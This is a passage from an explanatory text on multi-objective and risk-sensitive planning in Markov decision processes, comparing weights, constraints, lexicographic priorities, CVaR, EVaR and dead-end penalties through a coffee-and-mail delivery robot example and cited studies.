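When a robot learns from trial and error, the weight's effect also depends on the learning method. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the penalty for entering lava in a simulation where the robot also had to reach a goal and watch its battery. When the method added the rewards before learning from them, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, cut lava visits almost to their minimum, so larger weights made little further difference. The weights gave smoother control when the method applied them to each objective's advantage, a measure of how much better an action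 turned out than average.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similarly uneven response in simulated building heating, where a controller trades energy use against discomfort. At low weights on comfort, the optimal policy was not to heat at all. For the weighted methods, energy use and discomfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 cut the learning controllers' discomfort to about a seventh and increased their energy use by 5% and 9%. A designer who tried only a few widely spaced weights could easily miss the range where most of the trade-off occurs.

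### Policies that no weights select

Suppose a robot has three possible policies. Over a day, the first delivers 10 coffees and no letters, the second delivers no coffees and 10 letters, and the third delivers 4 of each. Give each coffee a weight w and each letter 1 − w. The scores are

(10, 0): 10w

(0, 10): 10(1 − w)

(4, 4): 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. Weights also miss policies wherever the trade-off curve bends inwards. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, explains that fixed penalties reach only the parts of the curve on its convex envelope, the outline of a string pulled tight around it. Trying more weights does not help, because they all lead to points on that outline.

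The robot can, however, beat the balanced policy (4, 4) on both tasks by tossing a coin each morning to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives 5 coffees and 5 letters on average. If the user cares about totals over a month, the balanced policy is not worth having, and the robot can alternate days instead.

A high average doesn't help if each day matters by itself. Every day, the coin-toss plan leaves the user without coffee or without mail. If the user judges a day by whichever delivery fell shorter, the coin toss scores 0 every day, although the smaller of its two averages is 5. The balanced policy scores 4. The same objection applies if the coffee and the mail are for different people, or if the robot will run only once.

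The two readings differ in whether the user's judgement applies to the average day or to each actual day. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that they coincide when the judgement is a weighted sum. For other judgements, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an approximation method with proven guarantees for the expected score of each run. A robot that optimizes such a score generally has to remember what it has delivered so far, since a fifth coffee is worth nothing if the robot has not yet delivered any letters that day.

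### Limits and the prices they imply

A constrained MDP optimizes one expected total while keeping others within stated limits. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. In the morning backlog, the user might drop the coffee weight and say, "Keep the penalties for mail and mess as low as you can, but don't leave my coffee request open for more than five stages on average."

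Bellman's equation alone does not solve this problem, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much of the limit the rest of the policy uses up. A linear programme, which optimizes a sum subject to conditions that are also sums, handles everything at once. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of stages in which the robot is in state s and takes action a, let c(s) be the penalty for mail and mess in state s, and let o(s) be 1 if the coffee request is open and 0 otherwise. The programme is

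minimize Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · c(s)

subject to

Σₐ x(t, a) = start(t) + Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · Pr(t | s, a), for every state t with work remaining

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · o(s) ≤ 5

x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here start(t) is the probability that the morning begins in state t. The balance condition requires the robot to act in each state as often as it begins or arrives there, which rules out frequencies that no policy could produce. Once the computer has found the best x, the policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

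For a robot that runs indefinitely, the frequencies become long-run fractions of time. They add up to 1, and the start term disappears. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) use this version in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* to maximize reward per unit of cost, which becomes average reward when every action costs 1.

Solving the coffee problem for different limits gives the following results:

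| Limit on expected stages with the request open | Best order of work | Penalty saved by relaxing the limit by one stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10.33 or more | mail, tidying, coffee | 0 |
| 6.33 to 10.33 | a mixture of "mail, tidying, coffee" and "mail, coffee, tidying" | 2.17 |
| 4.33 to 6.33 | a mixture of "mail, coffee, tidying" and "coffee, mail, tidying" | 4.33 |
| below 4.33 | none is possible | – |

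The last column is the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. It is the price per stage that the limit implies. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form most learning methods use:

max over policies π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total of the restricted quantity, and d is its limit. If λ is fixed, this is an ordinary MDP with a weight of λ on the restricted quantity. A constrained method therefore searches for the weight that makes the policy meet the limit. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, the method measures the average number of violations Ĉ after each round of learning and adds a small multiple of Ĉ − d to λ, so λ rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below, within a range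 from 0 to a cap.

A designer can check a limit by calculating the weight it implies. A limit of five stages implies a weight of 4.33 on each stage of waiting for coffee, although the user's earlier answers put it at 3. The designer should show the user both numbers, because they can't both be right. In the heating study, the extra energy needed to avoid each kelvin-hour of discomfort varied far more. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, it was at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. For the step from a weight of 2 to a hard comfort requirement, it was 0.069 for a controller that plans ahead with a model, and 0.13 and 0.39 for two learning methods.

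#### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Doing the mail first leaves the coffee request open for 6.33 stages on average, and doing the coffee first leaves it open for 4.33. The limit of five lies between them. The best policy starts with the coffee with probability 2/3 and with the mail with probability 1/3, which gives an average of exactly (2/3) × 4.33 + (1/3) × 6.33 = 5 stages. Its expected penalty for mail and mess is 28.4. If the robot can't randomize and keeps no count of failed attempts, it has to start with the coffee every time, and the expected penalty rises to 31.3.

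In general, the plan needs few random choices. A linear programme always has a best solution with no more positive unknowns than conditions, not counting the requirement that each unknown be at least zero. There is one balance condition for each state and one condition for the limit. Every state the robot visits needs at least one action, so at most one state can have two. Each additional limit can add one more random choice.

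No single weight on coffee produces this mixture reliably. At a weight of exactly 4.33, both orders are equally good and the planner may choose either. At slightly lower weights it always starts with the mail, and at slightly higher weights it always starts with the coffee.

Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, because the best action in a state can also depend on where the robot began. Suppose the robot has delivered the mail, the coffee request is open and the lab is untidy. If it started the morning in that state, it has 0.67 stages to spare and can sometimes tidy before fetching the coffee. If it reached the same state after delivering the mail first, it has to fetch the coffee at once.

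#### A limit on an average leaves single runs free

Under the mixed policy, the request is open for five stages on average. It is open for more than five on about 32% of mornings, and for more than ten on about 5%. Even if the robot always fetches the coffee first, it needs more than five stages on 24% of mornings, because four deliveries in a row can fail. Limiting the average to five stages therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will deliver the coffee within five stages on any given morning.

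The same study of ethical agents tried budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode. An episode can't contain half a violation, so a budget of 0.5 makes sense only as an average. An agent can meet it by committing one violation every second episode or ten violations every twentieth episode.

The designer can get closer to a promise by limiting the probability of a bad event. For coffee, the limited quantity would be 1 if the request is still open after five stages and 0 otherwise, with the stage number added to the state. The probability that the request is still open after five stages is 0.24 if the robot does the coffee first and at least 0.49 if it does the mail first. A limit of 0.25 therefore lets the robot do the mail first on at most about 4% of mornings, and no policy can meet a limit of 0.20. A limit of zero on a quantity that cannot be negative applies to every run, except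 runs of probability zero, because any violation with positive probability would raise the average above zero.

Even a requirement that must be met with certainty can be weak. Chen and colleagues require a robot to visit certain target states infinitely often with probability 1. They meet this requirement with almost no loss in efficiency by mixing a small probability of a wandering policy into the most efficient one. Sometimes no policy with finite memory can achieve the best efficiency, but one with unlimited memory can, by visiting the targets less and less often. In the lab, a requirement that the robot always eventually tidy again would allow gaps of a week, then a month, then a year, so a user who cares how often the robot tidies has to specify a rate.

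### Strict priority, with and without slack

With lexicographic priority, the robot compares policies on the top task and uses the next task only to choose among the policies that do best on it. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) applies this to reaching a target. Among the policies with the highest probability of getting there, it looks for the one that needs the fewest steps. This keeps the robot from wandering on the way, which a plain probability threshold would allow.

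Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, solve such problems by running value iteration once for each task. With coffee above mail and mail above tidiness, the computer first finds the best value for coffee using every action. In each state, it then removes the actions whose value for coffee falls short of the best by more than an allowance η. It runs value iteration for mail using only the actions that remain, removes more actions, and continues with tidiness:

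Aᵢ₊₁(s) = { a in Aᵢ(s) : max over a′ in Aᵢ(s) of Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ }

Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions still available for task i in state s, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the task's value for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible.

The allowance for each decision, η, comes from the slack δ, the total loss on a task that the designer will accept to improve lower-priority ones. Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ. If the robot gives up η at every decision forever, its discounted loss is η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η / (1 − γ) = δ. With a slack of 10 and γ = 0.9, each decision may reduce the task's value by at most 1.

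With zero slack, lower-priority tasks only break exact ties. This does little harm in the morning backlog, where the robot brings the coffee, then the mail, then tidies. It does much more harm when requests keep coming, because exact ties are rare when every action affects the probability of some later delay. Between requests, the best action for coffee is to wait where the robot can serve the next one soonest. If a request arrives with probability 0.2 per stage, one step away from that spot adds about 0.2 stages to the expected wait. The computer removes any action that is even slightly worse for coffee, so the robot never collects the mail.

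Slack is meant to prevent this, but it can also fail. At γ = 0.9, putting off the coffee for one stage in the backlog adds 0.66 discounted stages of waiting. To permit that, the slack must be at least 0.66 / 0.1 ≈ 6.6. Never bringing the coffee also adds about 6.6, because it repeats the same one-stage delay forever. The robot therefore cannot postpone the coffee even once with less slack, but can postpone it at every stage with more. In the second case, it does the mail and all the tidying first. Every action is then equally good for those tasks, so the robot brings coffee only if a tie-breaking rule favours it.

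Wray and colleagues describe their formula as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. Relaxing it would not help here, since a larger η permits more delays. The backlog is a difficult case because the robot can repeat the same delay. In route planning, for which they designed the method, a detour usually ends and the loss stays small.

Their test used road maps of ten American cities and a car that can drive itself on larger roads. Travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack, while the driver is alert, but avoiding fatigue comes first once the driver is tired. In the Boston example, the planner chose a direct route for an alert driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one. The test involved no drivers, so it demonstrates the planning method but not a gain in safety. The method took 16,219 seconds on the New York map, compared with 14,522 for a weighted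 sum.

They also prove that weights cannot always reproduce a priority policy. Their example has four states, and one task has priority in two of them while the other has priority in the rest. No fixed pair of weights makes the required action best in all four. This result depends on the priority order changing between states. In a finite model with one fixed order, large enough weights always reproduce the zero-slack policy. In the morning backlog, any coffee penalty above 4.33 does so.

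Other methods replace slack with a fixed threshold. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the robot can turn to the next task once the value of the higher one reaches a stated level. This threshold is similar to the limit in a constrained MDP. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) reports earlier work by Pineda and colleagues that rewrites a constrained MDP as a series of priority problems with slack. Strict priorities still differ from constraints because they keep the ordinary MDP's property of having one policy that is best from every starting state, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows.

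### The same morning under each rule

The table below compares the policies for the morning backlog. It measures tidiness in degree-stages, so a lab two degrees short for three stages counts as 6. The last column applies the original penalties of 3, 2 and 1 to every policy.

| Rule | Order of work | Stages with coffee request open | Stages with mail undelivered | Degree-stages of mess | Total penalty |
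|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3, 2 and 1 | mail, coffee, tidying | 6.33 | 2.00 | 18.67 | 41.7 |
| Coffee limit of 5 | coffee first with probability 2/3, otherwise mail first; tidying last | 5.00 | 4.89 | 18.67 | 43.4 |
| Strict priority, no slack | coffee, mail, tidying | 4.33 | 6.33 | 18.67 | 44.3 |
| Priority with slack above 6.6, ties going to coffee | mail, tidying, coffee | 10.33 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 45.0 |

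The last column shows how much worse the other rules do if the weights 3, 2 and 1 match how the user would trade one task against another. It cannot show which rule is best, because the weighted rule has the lowest total only because the total is calculated with that rule's own weights. Here the other rules' totals are at most 8% higher, though in the last row the coffee takes more than twice as long as it does under strict priority.

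The rules differ more when conditions change. Suppose the new, easily spilled cups lower the chance of a successful delivery from 0.3 to 0.15, so that coffee takes 7.67 stages on average. Under the weights, coffee's ratio drops to 0.39, below that of tidying, so the robot leaves the coffee until last and the user waits 13.67 stages. Strict priority still puts coffee first, and the user waits 7.67 stages. The limit of five can no longer be met, so the linear programme has no solution, and a learning method would raise λ until it reached its cap.

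A designer should choose between these methods based on what the user knows. Weights suit a user who can compare delays and doesn't mind the robot postponing coffee when it becomes slow to deliver. A limit suits a user who knows what level is acceptable, provided someone has checked that the robot can reach it. Strict priority needs the least information, but it is safe only if the robot has time that the top task doesn't need.

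### Weights and limits in robot experiments

Robots that learn to walk face a similar choice between moving fast and avoiding falls. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk forward without tilting more than about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) in any direction. They trained each method for 500 episodes, repeated the training at least ten times, and chose each method's settings by searching for high speed and few violations of the tilt limit.

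Their own method, ROGER, changes the weights while the robot moves. It gives forward speed a weight of 1 − Δ, where Δ is the sum of the squared ratios of each tilt to its limit, capped at 1. A robot that tilts sideways by half the limit gives speed a weight of 0.75, and one at the limit gives it no weight. The calculation uses a cautious estimate of the tilt, with a margin of three standard deviations. The main results were:

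| Method | Violations of the tilt limit during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | estimated probability 0.85 | about 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed weights, carefully tuned | 3 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO, which trains only on the penalties whenever they exceed a tolerance | 0 in 25,000 steps | about 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

The paper describes ROGER's speed as 50% greater than that of the tuned weights, but by its own figures the speed is double. Fixed weights kept the robot within the limit almost as well as the adaptive methods did, so ROGER's advantages are a faster robot and less tuning. The robot trained with ROGER was as fast as one trained for speed alone, which suggests that a fast gait with little tilt was possible and that the fixed penalty slowed the robot more than the limit required.

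A standard multiplier method did worse than the tuned weights, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong attribute such failures to the multiplier λ starting near zero, so that the robot breaks the limit repeatedly before λ has risen far enough. A limit therefore protects a real robot that learns by doing only if the robot respects it throughout training, not just at the end. ROGER also trained a physical robot of the same kind in five trials of about an hour without a fall. It did not prevent every fall on a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable.

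Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's six-legged Tachyon 3, had to stand up from random poses. They stated the task only as limits, such as reaching the target joint positions to within a thousandth of a radian or metre by the last step and never falling over. The multipliers served as weights. In simulation, policies trained on five hand-written rewards all failed to reach the upright pose, while a policy trained on just the pose and falling limits succeeded. A policy trained with all five kinds of limit then stood the physical robot up from all 19 poses tested.

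This is limited evidence against weights, because Ishihara and colleagues tested only five reward designs and say that a suitable reward may exist. The robot also did not meet every limit. They set the permitted probability of its body touching the floor to zero, but the final policy had a contact rate of 0.6% in simulation. They add that limits alone do not suit tasks with no natural stopping point, such as walking as fast as possible, where the designer still needs a reward to maximize.

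## Risk that expected reward ignores

Weights, limits on averages and strict priorities all compare expected totals. An expected total does not show how much the return varies from one run to the next, or whether a bad run destroys the robot. People use "risk" for both, and also for the chance that an action fails.

### Three meanings of risk

Expected reward already accounts for the chance of failure. With one action left, a risk-neutral robot prefers a sure reward of 1 for mail to a 0.3 chance of 3 for coffee, because the expected reward for coffee is only 0.9.

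Spread is the variation of the return around its average. Suppose the coffee reward rises to 4. Attempting delivery now yields 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, so the risk-neutral robot tries to deliver the coffee, and seven times in ten it gets no reward. A user who minds that might prefer the mail, but expected reward doesn't reflect this preference.

An irreversible loss is a rare event that permanently ends the robot's work, such as a fall down the stairs. Expected reward counts the fall only as heavily as the penalty the designer assigns to it. That penalty is hard to choose because a broken robot also cannot make any later deliveries.

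### Exponential utility

One way to penalize spread is to apply a curve to the return, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. With the exponential curve, the value of an uncertain return X is

U(X) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)]

E is the expected value, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive coefficient of risk aversion. U(X) is the sure return the user would accept in exchange for the gamble. It is close to the expected return when β is near 0 and approaches the worst possible return as β grows. Planning researchers also call U(X) the entropic risk measure. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) credits its use in MDPs to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

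At β = 0.5, the coffee attempt is worth

−2 · log(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × exp(−0.5 × 4)) ≈ 0.60

The mail is still worth 1, so the robot delivers it. Below about β = 0.13, the robot tries the coffee instead.

The effect of the coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer had written 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 4 and 1, and kept β at 0.5, the coffee would be worth 0.112 and the mail 0.1, so the robot would try the coffee.

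Dynamic programming still works. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the points already earned multiply every option by the same factor and cannot change the choice. Bellman's equation becomes

Vₜ(s) = R(s) + maxₐ { −C(a) − (1/β) · log Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) · exp(−β · Vₜ₋₁(s′)) }

Suppose the robot holds both items and has two stages left, with a coffee reward of 4 and β = 0.5. Delivering the mail first is worth 2.60 and trying the coffee first 1.70. The risk-neutral values are 3.20 and 3.54, in the opposite order. *RASR* (2022) notes that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the returns, the entropic measure is the only one whose rankings stay consistent from stage to stage. (The expectation is its limit at β = 0.)

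The method can still fail over a long run. Suppose an open coffee request loses 3 points per stage and each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Each further failure is 0.7 times as likely as the one before, but multiplies the exponential by exp(3β). If β is above about 0.12, the product of these two factors exceeds 1 and the value is minus infinity. A coefficient of 0.5, harmless in the one-stage choice, would therefore give every plan for serving the request a value of minus infinity.

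#### Discounting no longer stands for breakdown

For a risk-neutral robot, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 0.9 chance of continuing after each stage. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show that this equivalence fails for a risk-averse robot. In their example, a process loses 0.2 points per stage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is exactly −2, and β has no effect because nothing is uncertain. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each stage, the expected total is still −2, but the number of stages varies. Under the entropic formula, the value of this process is −2.7 at β = 0.25 and −6.1 at β = 0.5.

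Discounting also makes the robot less cautious about distant choices. A reward t stages away is multiplied by γᵗ, which has the same effect as reducing β. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a robot planning today would choose the mail if the coffee-or-mail choice came within 12 stages, and the coffee if it came later. If it planned again when that later choice arrived, it would choose the mail. The best discounted policy must therefore depend on the stage.

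*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version that applies the entropic formula again at every stage. There is then an optimal policy that depends only on the state, but the planner no longer maximizes the entropic value of the whole discounted return.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1 it averages the worst tenth of runs, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary expectation. It is measured in points of reward, so a user can understand it more easily than β. Seven coffee attempts in ten fail, so attempting the coffee has a CVaR of 0 at any level up to 0.7. Its CVaR exceeds that of the mail only at levels above about 0.93.

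Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest expected return possible when the outcome probabilities can change but none can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. A robot that maximizes CVaR at level 0.2 therefore behaves as if bad outcomes could be up to five times as likely as they are in its model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this kind of representation to connect risk-averse planning with planning for a model that may be wrong.

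#### A plan the robot later rejects

Suppose a coffee request arrives this morning with probability 0.25. If it does, the robot can take the corridor and lose 4 points through delay, or take a shortcut across a wet courtyard. On the shortcut, it has a one in ten chance of slipping and losing 20 points, and otherwise loses nothing. The user wants the plan with the best mean score over the worst fifth of mornings.

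Judged before any request arrives, the corridor plan loses 4 points on a quarter of mornings, so its worst fifth of mornings averages a loss of 4. Under the shortcut plan, the robot slips on 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5% of mornings. Its worst fifth averages a loss of 0.025 × 20 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the shortcut is better by this measure.

Once the request arrives, slips make up a tenth of the possible outcomes, so the worst fifth of shortcut trips averages a loss of 0.1 × 20 / 0.2 = 10. The corridor still loses 4, so by the same criterion at the same level, the robot should now take the corridor, although it has learned nothing new about the courtyard.

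The worst fifth of all mornings includes four-fifths of the mornings with a request, so the original plan was judged on most of those mornings, including many without a slip. After the request, the criterion covers only the worst fifth of the mornings with a request. To keep its plan, the robot would have to raise its level from 0.2 to 0.8 when the request came. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes this adjustment in general form, with each transition multiplying the current level by some factor.

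The right plan depends on what the user judges. If the user cares about the worst fifth of mornings, the robot should keep to the shortcut, because recalculating after the request would no longer measure risk across all mornings. If the user judges each coffee trip by itself, the designer should have applied the criterion to trips from the start.

#### Why a popular method fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a dynamic programme that keeps track of the level by adding it to the state, and many later papers adopted this method. Hau and colleagues showed that it can give the wrong answer however finely the computer divides the levels.

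In their counterexample, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state pays 10. In the other, the planner chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At level 0.5, the gamble gives

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

Choosing the sure option gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of outcomes are then all zeros. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic programme calculates 4.

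The error arises because the dynamic programme reverses the order of two choices in the second definition of CVaR. That definition fixes the policy before choosing the worst change of probabilities. The dynamic programme instead lets the policy respond to the changed probabilities, which no real policy can do. It assigns the second state a level of 0.6, at which the gamble and the sure option tie at 0. A planner could therefore pick the gamble and end up with −14.

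The method correctly evaluates a policy chosen in advance, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. Hau and colleagues also found that a similar published method for another measure, entropic value at risk, can overestimate the value of even such a policy.

#### Two methods that work

A planner can find the best CVaR by recording the reward earned so far. It uses the formula

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α }

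For a fixed target z, the robot minimizes its expected shortfall below z. This problem is an ordinary MDP once the state includes the running total. The computer repeats the calculation for different targets and keeps the best result. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect such methods. The drawback is that tracking the total adds many states. Recording a day's total in whole points from 0 to −500 would turn the office robot's 400 states into 200,400.

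The other method changes the criterion to nested CVaR, which takes the mean of the worst share of outcomes at every stage, working backwards from the last. The plan that is best at the start therefore remains best at later stages. Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, use a related criterion that mixes CVaR with the expectation, and prove that value iteration converges. In their tests on two simple MDPs, this criterion reduced the variance of the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) develops a learning method for stage-by-stage risk measures. The method can estimate the risk of each transition from small batches of samples.

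Nested values are hard to explain to a user. In the courtyard example, nested CVaR at level 0.2 scores the shortcut at a loss of 10 even before the request, four times the actual mean loss over the worst fifth of mornings. The robot consistently takes the corridor, both before and after the request, but the number it optimizes does not describe any share of mornings. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns against confusing CVaR of a whole return with the similarly named conditional measures that stage-by-stage models use.

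### A required probability of success

A user may find it easiest to state a requirement as a probability, such as "I want my coffee within five stages at least 70% of the time." Value at risk (VaR) fixes only the probability and finds the highest return that the robot meets or exceeds at least that often.

Neither depends on how bad the failures are. In the courtyard example, the robot slips on 2.5% of mornings, so the shortcut meets a requirement of "no loss on at least 95% of mornings" whether the penalty for a slip is 20 points or 20,000.

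Dynamic programming can maximize a probability of success directly, provided the state includes any stage number or running total that success depends on. Hau and colleagues prove that tracking the risk level finds the best policy for VaR, unlike for CVaR. The policy and the split of levels are both chosen to maximize VaR, so the order in which they are chosen doesn't matter.

The robot can behave strangely after a bad start. If it is holding the coffee after three failures, with one stage left before the deadline, its chance of success is 0.3. No plan can then meet the original 70% requirement if the user applies it again. After the deadline, delivering the coffee no longer improves the probability of success, so the robot has no reason to bring it. The designer needs a second objective, such as a penalty for each further stage of waiting.

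### Risk without a discount factor

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) avoids the fixed coefficient of exponential utility. The user chooses a level α between 0 and 1, as for CVaR, and the planner uses whichever β gives the highest value of

U_β(X) + (1/β) · log α

The second term is negative and penalizes small values of β, so the planner cannot just set β to zero. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies EVaR by ten, so the ranking of policies doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Su and colleagues find a nearly optimal policy by solving the exponential problem for a finite list of β values and keeping the best result.

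Their main result concerns total reward, with no discounting, in processes that eventually end whatever the policy. The table shows what an optimal policy may need to take into account under each criterion:

| Criterion | With discounting | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | state | state |
| Exponential utility | state and stage | state |
| EVaR | state and stage | state |
| Nested CVaR | state | state |
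| CVaR or VaR | history | history |

Their result allows a mix of positive and negative rewards, which earlier work on this problem excluded. It suits a robot whose work has a definite end better than one that receives endless requests, unless the model includes the robot's eventual breakdown.

Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops at a capital of 7. At α = 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 at a time and quits when only 1 is left, so never goes broke. At α = 0.9, the bets are larger, and the gambler always either reaches 7 or goes broke.

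They also recommend EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR at the same level, but it can be much more pessimistic. Take the long-horizon coffee-and-mail problem with rewards of 3 and 1, empty hands and N delivery attempts. Coffee first loses 6 + 4N points, since each attempt delays the mail as well. Mail first loses 11 + 3N. The two orders tie at five attempts, and mail first does better if the coffee takes longer. The criteria rank them as follows:

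| Criterion | Coffee first | Mail first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 19.3 | 21.0 | coffee |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.05 (equivalent sure loss) | 24.5 | 23.5 | mail |
| Mean loss in the worst 10% of runs | 45.0 | 40.2 | mail |
| EVaR at α = 0.1 (as a loss) | 62.9 | 53.7 | mail |
| Probability of losing at most 40 points | 0.94 | 0.96 | mail |
| Probability of coffee within five stages | 0.76 | 0.51 | coffee |

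The order a risk-averse user should want therefore depends on which risk worries them. They should want the mail first if they worry about very bad mornings, and the coffee first if they worry about late coffee.

### States with no way back

Suppose a robot loses 3 points per stage until it brings the coffee. If it falls down the stairs, it can never bring the coffee, so the penalties continue forever. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall makes the expected loss infinite. If every route carries some risk of a fall, careful and reckless plans both have infinite expected loss, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* offers two ways to compare them.

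The first is a finite penalty D for reaching a dead end, after which the process stops. In the paper's example, a safe action has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal. A risky action has a cost of 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. At D = 4, the risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one's. At D = 3.9, the planner chooses the risky action, even though it has a 50% chance of never reaching the goal.

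With any finite D, a large enough gain in reward can justify a risk of losing the robot. If the penalty is 500 and each stage saved is worth 3 points, a shortcut that saves one stage is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a fall by less than 3/500, or 0.6 percentage points. A robot that made 20 such trips a day at that added risk would last about eight days on average.

A state with a small chance of success can have an expected cost above the dead-end penalty D, so the planner would rate it worse than a dead end. The paper therefore caps the cost of every state at D, as if the robot could always give up and accept the penalty. With this cap, a low D makes the robot abandon difficult tasks as well as take dangerous routes. Fetching and delivering the coffee loses 13 points on average, so at D = 10 the robot would never start.

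The second way is to treat the loss as infinitely bad. The probability of reaching the goal then has strict priority over the expected cost of successful runs, so the robot will accept any delay for even the smallest gain in safety.

The two approaches give the same policies once D is above some threshold. There is no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but D = 500 was enough in all the paper's benchmark problems. Solving them with this penalty was at least ten times as fast as using the strict priority.

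Neither approach transfers directly to a robot that keeps receiving requests. The robot has no final goal, so the planner can't maximize the probability of reaching one. If every trip carries some danger, the policy with the lowest chance of a fall is to stay on the charger. The designer has to compare the danger of each trip with what the robot could still do afterward if it didn't fall.

### Reward for each unit of danger

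Wilson, Hudack and Sundaram (2021) make this comparison in *Planning for Package Deliveries in Risky Environments Over Multiple Epochs* for a robot that carries one package at a time from a depot. Delivering package j earns rⱼ, and the robot survives each leg of the round trip with probability ρⱼ. If it fails, the dispatcher pays a replacement cost θ and the robot makes no more deliveries. The same packages are available again each period (for example, each day).

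The best order within a day follows the reward-to-risk ratio, from highest to lowest:

rⱼρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ²)

The ratio divides the expected reward from the delivery by the chance of losing the robot during the round trip. The proof swaps neighbouring deliveries, as for Smith's ratio, but uses the chance of loss instead of time. The chance of surviving the whole day is the same in any order, so the order affects only which rewards the robot has collected before a possible failure.

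Suppose an office robot has three deliveries and a replacement cost of 20:

| Delivery | Reward | Chance of surviving each leg | Reward-to-risk ratio | When the robot makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, by the lift | 5 | 0.98 | 123.7 | every day |
| Mail, along the hallway | 2 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 28 or fewer days left |
| Coffee, down a flight of steps | 10 | 0.90 | 47.4 | 4 or fewer days left |

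The robot delivers the coffee last, even though it earns the most. If only the mail and the coffee remain, delivering the mail first earns an average of 1.98 + 0.9801 × 9 = 10.80, while delivering the coffee first earns an average of 9 + 0.81 × 1.98 = 10.60.

The last column comes from a second result, that the robot should make a delivery only if its ratio is greater than θ + V, where V is the expected value of all the days after this one. With five days left, the other four are worth 29.3, so the ratio must exceed 49.3 and the robot does not deliver the coffee. With four days left, the ratio has to exceed only 44.7. The robot takes more chances as the end approaches because the remaining days are worth less.

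Wilson and colleagues prove that when the robot's work has no end date, it should always make the delivery with the highest ratio. The robot is risk-neutral throughout, and it is cautious only because its model includes the value of its own future.

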